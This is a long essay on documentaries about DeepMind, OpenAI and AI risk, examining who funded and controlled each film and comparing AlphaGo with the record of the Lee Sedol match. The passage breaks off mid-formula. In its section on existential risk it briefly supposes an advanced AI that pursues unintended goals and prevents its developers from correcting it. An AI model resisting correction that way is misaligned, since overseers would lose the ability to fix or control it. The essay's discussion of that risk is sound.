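# Documentary films about DeepMind, OpenAI and AI risk

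## The films and the events behind them

Since 2017, directors have made a small number of feature-length documentaries about the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the harm their systems might do. The best known are *AlphaGo* (2017) and *The Thinking Game* (2024), both about the London laboratory DeepMind; *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), which consists mostly of warnings; and *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), in which a director about to become a father asks the heads of leading laboratories what sort of world the child will live in. For many people, a film is the closest they will get to seeing inside an AI laboratory, so it matters how these films retell the events that people treat as turning points in AI, how they treat the danger, and how far some of them promote the laboratories they portray.

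### The laboratories

Demis Hassabis, a former child chess prodigy, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), Hassabis believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks, was achievable and should be developed safely and deliberately. Google bought the company in 2014, and it is now called Google DeepMind.

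DeepMind's management has changed since the films were made. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become the laboratory's chair, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running it day to day. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the work at the centre of *The Thinking Game*, has left for the rival laboratory Anthropic. Hassabis described AGI as "close at hand" in a message to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis).

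OpenAI, based in San Francisco, began as a non-profit in 2015. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, the engineer Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, who left the board in 2018 after a fight over control. One of its early showpieces was a program that played Dota 2, an online battle game between teams of five. Most people first heard of the company after it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. When comparing the films, it matters whether a director asked for access before or after that release, because OpenAI went from a research group that few outsiders knew to one of the most sought-after companies in the world.

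### Go, and the shape of a protein

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and the other's stones. Kempler's *AlphaGo Review* traces the game to China more than 2,500 years ago and makes the usual comparison between the number of possible positions and the number of atoms in the visible universe. If anything, this understates the number of legal positions, which is roughly 10^170, compared with about 10^80 atoms. No computer can check every line of play, and even professionals find it hard to judge who is ahead in the middle of a game.

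DeepMind's program, also called AlphaGo, got round this with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One network proposed promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so AlphaGo searched only a small part of the tree of possible games. The networks learned first from records of human play and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. Hollander (2017), in the Tribeca festival's listing for *AlphaGo*, says that expert players and AI researchers had thought mastery of Go was at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, in Seoul for a prize of a million dollars. It won four of the five games.

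*The Thinking Game* leads up to a scientific result that is harder to film than a match. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, the amino acids, and the chain folds up into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely decides what the protein can do in the body, and so which drugs might act on it. Biologists can read off the order of the amino acids fairly cheaply, but measuring the folded shape in a laboratory can take months or years. To predict a protein's structure is to start from the sequence alone and calculate where the atoms end up. (This is a different thing from explaining how the chain gets there.)

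The Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, or CASP, is a recurring contest for such predictions. Its organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and judges compare the teams' predictions with the experimental results. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's system AlphaFold finished far ahead of the other entries, and its predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments. Hassabis and Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

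### What people fear from advanced AI

Some of the fear is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Developers are trying to build systems more capable than people, but they cannot yet make sure that such a system will pursue the goals they intended, and it might prevent them from correcting the mistake. Many of the people who warn about this risk have also helped build AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI and who left Google to speak freely about its dangers, asks in *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) how often a less intelligent thing has controlled a more intelligent one. TheWrap's *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* (2026) quotes that question, along with Altman's remark to a congressional panel: "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." ChessBase's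 *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presents a short video in which Hassabis explains why AI going rogue is a worry.

Even without a rogue AI, a government or company that controls very capable AI might become impossible to remove, and laboratories racing each other may skimp on testing. The 2026 films deal with some harms that have already happened: faked sexual images, the electricity and water that data centres use, and the death by suicide in 2024 of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida who had been attached for months to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, and they settled in January 2026.

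Critics disagree about how these concerns fit together. Nick Holt, who directed *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, treats Setzer's death as an early result of the same haste that could later produce something worse. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) instead presents the promise of AGI as a sales pitch to investors, according to *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026). If that is right, even an alarming film can help a laboratory, because it portrays the product as immensely powerful.

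### The films

The table gives the date each film was first shown to an audience, which is sometimes well before its general release. For example, *AlphaGo* had its world premiere in April 2017, which Garlock (2017) covered in *AlphaGo film finds the humanity in the code*, but many listings use the date of its cinema opening that September. The date for *Artificial Gamer* comes from Anderson's (2021) review of the film.

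| Film | Year | Director | Subject | Cooperation from laboratories | First release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaGo* | 2017 | Greg Kohs | The match in Seoul | DeepMind let the crew film its team | Tribeca festival, New York, 21 April 2017 |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | 2018 | Chris Paine | Benefits and, mainly, dangers of AI | Interviews only; Musk is among the speakers | 5 April 2018 |
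| *iHuman* | 2019 | Tonje Hessen Schei | AI, surveillance and power | Interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist | IDFA festival, Amsterdam, 23 November 2019 |
| *Artificial Gamer* | 2021 | Chad Herschberger | OpenAI's Dota 2 program | OpenAI gave access, footage and engineers' time | 29 October 2021 |
| *The Thinking Game* | 2024 | Greg Kohs | Hassabis, DeepMind and AlphaFold | DeepMind let the crew film over five years | Tribeca festival, 7 June 2024 (YouTube, 26 November 2025) |
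| *Deepfaking Sam Altman* | 2025 | Adam Bhala Lough | A failed attempt to interview Altman, and the chatbot that replaced him | None from Altman | SXSW festival, Austin, March 2025 |
| *Ghost in the Machine* | 2026 | Valerie Veatch | The history of AI, with its links to eugenics | None reported; Veatch relies on outside experts | Sundance festival, Utah, 26 January 2026 |
| *The AI Doc* | 2026 | Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell | Hopes and fears about AI, seen by an expectant father | Interviews with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | Sundance festival, 27 January 2026 |
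| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | 2026 | Nick Holt | The origins of AI and the rivalry among its builders | Interviews with Hassabis and with engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic | Tribeca festival, 6 June 2026 (Channel 4, 12 November 2026) |

### Access, commission and final cut

An access film is a documentary that depends on its subject letting the crew in, whoever pays for it. *Artificial Gamer* is a clear example. Its director, Herschberger, told Science & Film that OpenAI was eager to publicize the project and gave the filmmakers plenty of help, and that the film was in no way an exposé and stayed out of the company's internal dynamics. There is nothing underhand in that, but viewers will need other sources to learn how OpenAI was run in those years.

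A commissioned film is one that its subject asked for, paid for or had produced. *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (Cohen, 2026) traces *The Thinking Game* to nearly a decade earlier, when Hassabis asked Kohs how he would document the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, if he could go back in time. If that question amounted to a request for a film, *The Thinking Game* counts as commissioned, regardless of who paid for it.

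An independent film starts with a filmmaker, a producer or a broadcaster, and its subject neither pays for it nor has a right to approve it. Channel 4, a British broadcaster, commissioned Holt's film in 2024 by asking the filmmakers to look into AI, as Holt recounts in Creamer (2026), *BTS – AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*. Independent directors still need people to talk to them, and some refuse. Altman and Musk gave Holt no interview, according to Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc ‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’*. Silverstein (2026), *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, reports that the makers of *The AI Doc* spoke to about 140 people beforehand and interviewed more than 40 on camera, including Altman, while Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, declined. An interview gives a director much less access than having a crew in the office for five years,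 because the director learns only what the speaker chooses to tell, though the speaker controls little beyond their own answers.

Lough planned a conventional biography of Altman and had Altman's personal phone number, but could not get an interview after months of trying. Lough then had a chatbot built from Altman's published words and a clone of Altman's voice, and interviewed that instead. The resulting film contains no first-hand information from inside OpenAI.

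Final cut is the right to decide what the finished film contains. Contracts between the director, producers and funders usually settle who has it. The film's subject may have no rights, or may have the right to see the film before release and point out errors, to remove confidential material, or to veto the film. The phrase "had approval" can cover most of these arrangements, though they differ greatly. Lough told shirin anlen and Katerina Cizek (2025), in *The Synthesis*, that more and more subjects now approach filmmakers themselves, "but it's a double edged sword, because they want full control". Lough was talking chiefly about musicians and athletes, so the remark is not evidence about any AI laboratory, though a laboratory could make a similar deal.

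The subject of a documentary also has influence outside any contract. A company decides which meetings the crew may attend and can stop cooperating halfway through, so a director who wants continued access has a reason to stay on good terms. Kohs has made two films with DeepMind's cooperation. This may reflect only mutual trust, but outsiders would find that hard to distinguish from dependence.

### Four tests of promotion

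A film is promotion to the extent that it serves its subject's interests. Four questions help to judge that:

1. Who paid for the film?
2. Who controlled the final cut?
3. What unfavourable facts did the makers leave out?
4. Who distributed it?

HanCinema's *Documentary About Go Champ Lee Se-dol to Premiere at Tribeca* called *AlphaGo* "essentially an extended promo, made by Google DeepMind" before the film had premiered. The description may be fair, but knowing who made a film is not enough to show that it is promotional. A company can pay for a film and leave the director alone, while a film paid for by a broadcaster can still flatter its subject because the director needed access or liked the people.

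In principle, control over the edit matters more, because whoever has it can remove anything damaging. But a company with a veto may not use it, and one that used it only to protect trade secrets would have done little to distort the story.

Omission is the hardest of the four to apply fairly, because a ninety-minute film leaves out nearly everything. An omission should count against the makers only if the fact is unfavourable to the subject, the makers could have known it before they finished, and it bears on the story they chose to tell. For example, a film about a Go match could fairly leave out Google's taxes, but not the game that the program lost.

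Distribution alone doesn't show who shaped a film. *The Thinking Game* was released free on Google DeepMind's own YouTube channel, so the company was evidently happy for people to see it. Musk, who appears in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, paid for a weekend of free streaming of the film in April 2018. The film warns against AI, as Musk had done in public for years. He evidently liked its message, but his sponsorship doesn't mean that he influenced the content.

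A film can pass all four tests and still be unbalanced. TheWrap's reviewer admired Holt's documentary but noted that it spends almost no time on AI's possible benefits. The tests measure only whether a film serves its subject, and a film can be one-sided without any laboratory's involvement. But when several tests suggest that a film serves its subject, and its makers must have known what they were leaving out, there is a strong case for calling it promotion.

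### What the evidence can show

Credits, company statements and interviews with directors can establish who paid for a film and who had a say in it, although contracts are rarely public and much of the other evidence comes from people promoting the film. Festival listings need particular care because they are written to attract audiences. In Tribeca's listing for *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, for example, Neece calls the film the "definitive documentary on AI's origins".

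Comparing a film with game records, scientific papers and news reports of the time will reveal errors and omissions, but seldom the reasons for them. The choice and order of a film's speakers, images, music and narration show which views the makers favored, but reveal little about whether audiences agreed. People who appeared in a film can describe how the makers treated them and what they cut, though some have reputations to protect and others have grievances.

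Audience figures measure how many people a film reached, but only roughly, since one person can account for several YouTube views and a view does not necessarily mean that anyone watched to the end. Only research on viewers can directly test how a film affects what they believe and remember. A survey may find that people who saw a film worry more about AI, but they may have been worried already and watched it for that reason. To attribute the difference to the film, researchers need to question people before and after they watch it or, preferably, randomly assign some people to watch it and compare them with people who did not.

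## Who paid for the films and who controlled them

Of the four main films, only *The Thinking Game* has a publicly reported backer, Google. For the other three, the production record consists of credits, publicity and what the filmmakers chose to tell interviewers. These sources usually show who started a film and who released it, but seldom who paid for it. The public record doesn't establish who had final cut on any of the four films.

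### How a recording became *AlphaGo*

*AlphaGo* began when Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, Google's in-house creative team, whether it could send someone to film the match in Seoul. The film's producer, Gary Krieg, who was working at the lab at the time, told the story in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, an interview with him and the director, Greg Kohs. Krieg and Kohs knew each other from making commercials. Kohs had also worked for the lab before, and Krieg said they knew him there as "a trusted filmmaker".

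They decided to film more than the match so that the story would be more complete. In the weeks beforehand, the crew went to London to record what Krieg calls "code lock", the point at which DeepMind's engineers stopped changing the program. Krieg said that by their second day in Seoul they realised they had a feature film.

Hassabis asked for a record of an event, and the filmmakers made something bigger. DeepMind let them film before anyone knew who would win, which a company that only wanted an advertisement might not have done. But the risk was small, because Google could probably have left the footage in an archive if AlphaGo had lost badly.

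Moxie Pictures' page for *AlphaGo* lists Moxie as the production company, Dan Levinson and Robert Fernandez as executive producers, and Krieg, Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot as producers. It does not credit Google or mention that one of the producers was at Google when filming started. Someone who read only these credits would take *AlphaGo* for an ordinary independent production.

Google presumably paid for the first stage, since its team arranged the crew. Nobody has said publicly who paid for the editing, the score and the festival run, which can cost more than the shoot for a feature. HanCinema describes the film as made by Google DeepMind, which is fair for how the film began, but the evidence doesn't show that this is true of the finished film.

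Outside companies distributed *AlphaGo*. Wikipedia lists Netflix as a distributor, and ROCO Films, which licenses documentaries to schools and other groups, handles the educational and international rights. Kohs says the film is now free on YouTube. Hassabis and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, posed with Kohs after the premiere in a photograph that Garlock published, so DeepMind was evidently happy to be associated with the film. *AlphaGo* looks at least partly like Google's film in its funding but independent in its distribution, and there is almost no evidence about who controlled it.

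### Six years inside DeepMind

There is more evidence about *The Thinking Game*, and most of it suggests that Google paid for the film or had some control over it. The weakest evidence is a question about the Manhattan Project that Hassabis asked Kohs around the time of the Seoul match.

Kohs tells the story differently, saying the crew "took up a mission" to keep filming at DeepMind after *AlphaGo*. The publicity for Broadway Podcast Network's *Director Kohs Talks The Future With The Doc "The Thinking Game"* (2025) goes further and credits Kohs with having the idea and taking the risk. These accounts can all be roughly true, because Hassabis may have suggested a record for posterity and Kohs may have pushed to make it a film.

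The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which draws on Ben Cohen's report in The Wall Street Journal, states that Google funded the production of *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright. If that is right, it is a commissioned film, no matter who had the idea. Kohs risked several years of work, but Google bore the financial risk.

This claim comes from one newspaper's retelling of another's story, and a statement from Google would be better evidence. It fits with Google later giving away a film that had been on sale, since the copyright owner normally decides where a film can be shown and whether to charge for it.

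Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that he and Krieg had clearance to go anywhere in the laboratory, provided they didn't tell one team what they had seen another doing. According to The Express Tribune, they filmed from 2018 to 2024, including in secure areas that DeepMind hid from some of its own staff. Kohs also filmed Hassabis during commutes and at home, often between ten at night and four in the morning.

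DeepMind keeps projects secret from employees on other teams, so someone there probably checked the film before its release. Checking for trade secrets is a much narrower power than a veto over the story, but the two can be hard to separate in practice, especially when the company also owns the film.

Hassabis also influenced the film more openly. Krieg recalled Hassabis's early advice to "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Krieg liked this because it put the people at the centre. It may also have been good advice on purely artistic grounds, since Kohs said the early cuts contained so much science that test audiences couldn't follow them and the team had to simplify them.

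But the advice to focus on why DeepMind does its work, rather than how, also suited the company. Almost any company will answer "why" with its most appealing goals, and DeepMind's are curing diseases and understanding the universe. Questions about "how" are mostly about algorithms, but they can also lead to where the money comes from, how much computing power the research uses, and what Google expects in return.

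The filmmakers had an ending in mind from early on. During the first year of filming, they learned that predicting protein structures might be worth a Nobel Prize, and they pinned a card with a sketch of a medal to the bulletin board where they were planning the film. They called it "ABBA" so as not to jinx it. Hassabis would ask what the card was, and they wouldn't tell him. He had evidently seen the board, but that doesn't mean he had any say over what went on it. A possible Nobel is reason enough for a director to follow AlphaFold over DeepMind's many other projects, so the film's focus doesn't imply corporate pressure.

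### A production company with Google as a client

The credits of *The Thinking Game* contain a clearer link to Google. BiosAgenda's Dutch cinema listing names two production companies, Across the Pond Productions and Reel As Dirt. Reel As Dirt also worked on *AlphaGo*. Wikipedia adds a third company, Cityspeak Films.

Across the Pond Productions is almost certainly the London agency Across the Pond, which makes campaigns for technology companies. In its trade directory profile, APA's *Across the Pond*, the agency says that it "started life inside Google" and still works with the company. The client list in another, IPA's *Across the Pond*, begins with Google, YouTube and DeepMind. In LBB's *Showing key opinion formers the impact of YouTube on the creative economy*, the agency says that its founder, a television producer, saw that online video was about to take off and that Google would need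 help with it. It also professes "a profound belief in the benefits that technology can bring to humankind".

One of the companies that made *The Thinking Game* earns part of its income by promoting the film's subject. It is unclear whether that company shaped the story or only hired the equipment and ran the payroll. The credits in The Film Collaborative's *The Thinking Game* also name two executive producers, Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes, without giving their employers. Their employers could indicate who funded the film, because an executive producer often represents whoever is paying.

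For its first year and a half, the film circulated much as an independent documentary would. After its Tribeca premiere, it went on sale through Amazon, iTunes and Google in February 2025. Elkon's *THE THINKING GAME* reports that it ran in American cinemas through the In Real Life Movie Club. Dartmouth Films, which describes itself as a pioneer of independent documentaries, handled the British release, which Tayor's *The Thinking Game* dates to 21 March 2025. Tayor's review presents Kohs as his own producer, and a reader could easily conclude from it that nobody at Google was involved.

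Google announced the free YouTube release that November to mark five years of AlphaFold. The announcement credits "the award-winning team behind AlphaGo" but doesn't mention who paid. DeepMind has been more open elsewhere, and the credits for Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, presented by the mathematician Hannah Fry, end with "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". A similar line in the announcement would have told viewers who paid for the film.

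The Express Tribune concedes that *The Thinking Game* is "undeniably flattering" but thinks that critics who call it advertising miss the point, because it shows the researchers' doubts and obsessions. This defence is weak, because setbacks make a success more impressive and a skilled promotional film would include them. Kohs is a real documentary maker with his own methods, and Hassabis seems to have trusted him to use them. That trust helps to explain why the film is good, but it doesn't make the film independent. DeepMind's parent company reportedly paid for it and owns it, and now gives it away on DeepMind's own channel. Only the question of final cut keeps the film from failing all three tests of independence, which are funding, control and distribution.

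### Musk's free weekend

As far as anyone has shown, Elon Musk paid only to let people watch *Do You Trust This Computer?* for free, though people often remember it as his film.

The credits indicate that the filmmakers ran the production themselves. Chris Paine directed the film, and he and Tiffany Asakawa were its executive producers, according to the press kit, Papercut Films' *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018). Papercut is Paine's company and worked in association with Diamond Docs, whose founders include the film's writer, Mark Monroe, and its editor, Paul Crowder. A third company, Cinetic Media, advises filmmakers on finance and sales. Neither the press kit nor the longer credits in The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* name anyone who funded the film. Cinetic may have found investors, who can choose not to be credited.

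Musk contributed later, by paying for the film to stream free. BroadwayWorld reported that the producers announced this on the night of the premiere. The film would be free on its website from Thursday midnight through Saturday midnight, after which people would have to rent or buy it. (GeekWire gave the end as Sunday.) Musk praised "Chris and his team" and said he was paying because the subject was important and many people should see the film. Neither he nor the producers said how much he paid. The film was already finished, so the sponsorship could have affected its content only if Paine had known about it or hoped for it during the edit, and nothing suggests that he did. But the original funders are unnamed, so Musk can't be ruled out as one of them.

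Paine's earlier film *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011) had followed the revival of electric cars at Nissan, General Motors and Tesla, which Musk runs. Tesla had cooperated with Paine once and then worked with him again, as DeepMind did with Kohs. But Musk was one of 26 people in the new film's cast list, and most of them had no connection to his businesses.

Apart from spreading a message he agreed with, Musk had several interests in the film's subject in April 2018. Tesla was developing AI for self-driving cars. He was backing Neuralink, which was working on brain implants that he presents in the film as a way for people to keep up with machines. He had also helped found OpenAI, a competitor of DeepMind, the laboratory he singles out in the film.

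On 20 February 2018, about six weeks before the premiere, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave its board but would continue to donate and give advice. It cited a potential conflict of interest as Tesla did more work on AI, and *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) reported the same reason.

OpenAI later gave a less friendly account in a timeline it published while Musk was suing the company. According to the timeline, he demanded majority ownership, full control and the post of chief executive of a planned for-profit company in autumn 2017. In January 2018, it says, he called OpenAI's failure certain unless it merged with Tesla. OpenAI had strong reason to choose facts that hurt Musk, but a struggle over control would explain the timing of his exit at least as well as the announcement did.

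Paine spent about a year on the edit, so Musk probably gave his interview while he was still on OpenAI's board. By the time he paid for the free weekend, he was a donor and adviser. Both times, he was warning the public about one laboratory while helping to fund its rival. He could have supported OpenAI because he was worried about DeepMind, so the funding doesn't make his warning insincere. But viewers ought to have known about it, and the press kit calls him only an "engineer & entrepreneur" and mentions none of his companies.

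The same press kit calls another speaker, Shivon Zilis, "OpenAI director", and ROCO Films repeats the description in its catalogue. If it means she sat on the board, it doesn't match OpenAI's announcement of 20 February, which listed four members: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Holden Karnofsky and Sam Altman. OpenAI planned to add a fifth soon but didn't name them. Papercut may have been using "director" loosely. Either way, it mentioned Zilis's link to OpenAI but not Musk's, which is much better known.

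*Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported that Musk promoted the film on Twitter the morning after its premiere. His money and following gave it an audience that few documentaries get in their first weekend. The distribution test therefore counts somewhat against the film, because Musk speaks in it and paid to spread it. The credits suggest that Paine controlled the film. The funding test can't be applied until someone names the investors.

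### How *The AI Doc* got its interviews

No AI laboratory appears to have helped start *The AI Doc*. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the producer Daniel Kwan traces the film to March 2023, the week after *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won seven Oscars. "A couple of guys from Silicon Valley", whom Kwan doesn't name, got in touch, asked him and fellow producer Jonathan Wang what they knew about AI, and warned that it was coming fast. Kwan and Wang put together a team that included people from *Navalny*, the documentary that had won Daniel Roher an Oscar that year. Diane Becker, Shane Boris and Ted Tremper also joined as producers. Roher later became a director of the film and brought in Charlie Tyrell.

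Tremper did most of the work of finding people to interview. According to SHOOTonline's *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), he emailed more than 80 industry leaders three weeks after the Oscars and received six replies. Those six led him to others through many off-the-record conversations, and he gradually worked out who believed what. Kwan says that Tremper won the trust of people "from the bottom all the way to the top", including the chief executives.

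Most of the chief executives refused at first, but Tremper "just kept circling back", Roher said in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*. Roher told TheWrap that the team worked every connection it could find, asking who knew an executive's chief of staff or, half-jokingly, who knew the babysitter. Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis all eventually sat for interviews. Musk agreed too, but stopped answering at the last minute. Becker and Tremper also describe this in The Business' *A human conversation with the producers of ‘The AI Doc’* (2026), though other reports say he simply declined.

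The filmmakers haven't explained what changed the executives' minds. Persistence clearly helped, and the Oscars probably did too. Once one chief executive had agreed, the others may have preferred to appear rather than let a competitor speak for the industry. The filmmakers also haven't said whether they agreed to any conditions in those off-the-record conversations, such as sharing questions in advance, avoiding certain topics or letting the executives see their quotations before release.

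Whatever the terms were, Roher does not seem worried about losing access. He told Toronto Life that he found Altman's views on how companies release AI "insufficient", and compared the chief executives to gossiping teenagers.

Campaigners had a clearer interest in *The AI Doc*. Tristan Harris, one of the main voices in the film, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that argues for tighter control of AI and social media. Kwan credits Harris and his co-founder, Aza Raskin, with making him see that companies were rushing out AI without a plan. Four days before the film opened, the Center released *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* (2026), a podcast episode with three of the producers, and urged listeners to take their friends and family to see the film. SHOOTonline reports that Harris has no financial stake in it, but he hopes it will start a movement, and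 Wang wanted it to bring about social change. Harris's part in promoting the film is relevant to how viewers judge what he says in it.

It is hard to say who was in charge of the edit or who made the final decision when the filmmakers disagreed. Roher told TheWrap that as many as twelve people were working as directors, producers and editors at once. Wang described the job as balancing the views of five producers, each with different concerns, from the environment to the loss of human wisdom. With that many people arguing over the film, no single outsider could easily have steered it.

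Focus Features, part of Universal, released *The AI Doc* in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its question-and-answer page with Kwan and Wang doesn't list the investors or give the date Focus became involved. No laboratory is publicly known to have paid for, edited or released the film.

### What the contracts would settle

Nobody has published the budget or contracts for any of the four films. The most informative document would be different for each film.

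The agreement between Google and Kohs would show who controlled *The Thinking Game*. If Google owns the film, only a clause giving Kohs final cut would formally protect his independence. Directors of commissioned films sometimes get such a clause, and it would mean Google had much less control over the film. In the Ain't It Cool News interview, Kohs and Krieg talk freely about access, secrecy and test audiences, but they don't discuss who approved the finished version.

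The same agreement might show who owns the unused footage. Six years of filming must have produced far more than the film's 83 minutes, including research that came to nothing and meetings DeepMind might not want seen. If Google owns that footage too, it can decide whether future historians see it, which may matter more than how one documentary was edited.

A list of investors would be most useful for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, because it would show whether Musk helped fund the film. If he did, the free weekend would look more like the last stage of a project he had backed from the start. Otherwise, his part was what it appears to be, an interview followed by generous publicity. Paine has said the idea behind the film was to find out what smart people are actually afraid of, and nothing on record contradicts him.

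The budget of *AlphaGo* would show how far Google's support went beyond the first shoot. The useful documents for *The AI Doc* would be the release forms that the three chief executives signed. A standard form lets the filmmakers edit an interview as they like, so any changes to it would show what the laboratories' lawyers were worried about.

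## AlphaGo compared with the record of the match

*AlphaGo* gets the basic facts of the match right. It covers the five games in order, with the correct results, and gives plenty of time to the one DeepMind lost. It is less reliable about what the events meant, especially how good Lee Sedol's most famous move was and what he gained from losing.

### Fan Hui's defeat

AlphaGo's first opponent in the film is Fan Hui, a professional player who left China for France at 18 and became European champion. Hassabis invited him to London in 2015 to hear about a "Go project". In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine transcript of the film, Fan recalls half expecting DeepMind to attach wires to his head and scan his brain. That October, he lost all five games of a match against AlphaGo. At one point he went out alone for about an hour, and one of his hosts worried that he wouldn't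 come back.

The film leaves out that Fan also played five informal games at a faster pace and won two of them, as DeepMind's paper in *Nature* reported the following January. He says in the film that AlphaGo won all the games, which is true of the formal match but makes the program sound stronger than it was at the time. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, an account of the games for Go players, reports that AlphaGo made clear errors against Fan and that modern programs rate Fan's play as better in parts of the middle game. Fan played his best game first, and his play got worse as he tried harder to force a result.

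The film then shows news clips, including one announcing that researchers had "solved" Go. Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, which would mean working out what happens when both sides play perfectly. The film soon shows how little the result impressed other players. Fan's wife told him to stay off the internet, where people were saying that he had lived in Europe too long to count as a real professional. Fan was ranked 2-dan, while Lee held the highest rank, 9-dan. The doubters had reason to doubt, as Minocher (2024) notes in *The technological drama of AI* that DeepMind's own paper rated AlphaGo well below Lee.

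### A known weakness and a laptop

The scenes in London are some of the film's best evidence, because the crew shot them before anyone knew how the match would end. Fan had come back as an adviser, and after playing AlphaGo morning and afternoon he found what he calls a "big weakness". A researcher explains that in certain positions the program could become "completely delusional" and judge a group of stones alive when it was dead, meaning the opponent could capture it whatever its owner did. The team had just lost a game in a test match in a way that would have made them "look extremely foolish" in public. They ran out of time to fix the problem.

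Before AlphaGo's play collapsed in game four, DeepMind's researchers had said on camera that they feared this kind of failure. That footage is stronger evidence that they knew about the risk than a claim made afterward would be.

Lee knew much less about his opponent. He had only Fan's games to study. When he asked Hassabis in a video call how much the program had improved, Hassabis said he couldn't say much, but that it was significantly stronger. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. That was a reasonable guess from the games he had seen, though it looks arrogant in hindsight.

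The film is misleading about the hardware. Two team members put version 18 of AlphaGo on a laptop and fly to Seoul. Brenden Lake, a data scientist at New York University, complained in MIT Technology Review that this makes it look as if Lee could have opened the laptop and started playing. Against Fan, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, while Crazy Stone, which Minocher describes as its closest competitor, used 32 processors. DeepMind later reported that the version in Seoul used 48 of Google's custom AI chips. The laptop scene makes the match look like a few clever people against a champion, but they also had the backing of one of the world's richest companies.

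### Five games in Seoul

| Game | Date in March 2016 | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves | The film's main moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | White | AlphaGo | 186 | Lee's shock at losing |
| 2 | 10 | Black | AlphaGo | 211 | Move 37 |
| 3 | 12 | White | AlphaGo | 176 | Lee's apology |
| 4 | 13 | Black | Lee | 180 | Move 78 |
| 5 | 15 | White | AlphaGo | 280 | DeepMind's team doubts its own program |

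In the first game, Lee looks up at Aja Huang as he would at any opponent, but he can't learn anything from Huang's face because Huang, a DeepMind programmer, is only placing AlphaGo's stones. Lee later told The New York Times that he found it disconcerting not to have a true human opponent. The Star also ran the interview, as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). DeepMind's staff study Lee's face from their control room, and when AlphaGo invades his territory, one of them remarks, "That is not a confident face."

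Kohs had worked at NFL Films, which makes films about American football, and he needed to make Go exciting for people who can't tell who is winning. He shows engineers in the control room reading out AlphaGo's estimate of its chances, which works like a scoreboard. He also reduces hours of Lee's thinking to twitches, gasps and frustrated looks, and uses Volker Bertelmann's orchestral score to signal when viewers should worry.

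These techniques are limited as evidence. The scoreboard shows AlphaGo's own estimate of who is winning, and in the fourth game that estimate lagged far behind the position on the board for several moves. The close-ups show that Lee was shaken, but viewers have to trust the editor about which move he was reacting to.

The film is unusual for a sports story because it presents both sides sympathetically. DeepMind's researchers want to win but can hardly bear to watch Lee lose. After the third game, which decided the match, one of them says, "I couldn't celebrate." Hassabis admits to feeling ambivalent. These reactions seem sincere and also make DeepMind very likeable.

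### Move 37

Lee had gone out to smoke when AlphaGo played move 37 of game two, and the film shows these events in the right order. Some academic accounts have Lee leaving after the move, as though it had driven him from the room. Minocher credits the researcher Philippe Sormani with correcting this mistake.

The move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players normally do this on the fourth line from the edge, against a stone on the third. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which seemed to give Lee too much territory underneath. Crosbie writes in *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'* that the commentators wondered whether Huang had put the stone in the wrong place. As the game went on, the stone turned out to connect distant parts of the board and support several weak groups.

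A DeepMind researcher says in the film that AlphaGo gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play Move 37. The figure is an estimate for that one position from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that had learned from records of human games to predict a person's next move. It doesn't measure the move's quality, since the network would give a similar figure to many terrible moves. DeepMind's web page about AlphaGo more vaguely describes a move with "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which could easily mean the chance that AlphaGo would play it.

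AlphaGo chose the move anyway because it didn't simply copy people. The *Nature* paper describes how the program explored possible continuations thousands of times before each move. At every step, it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

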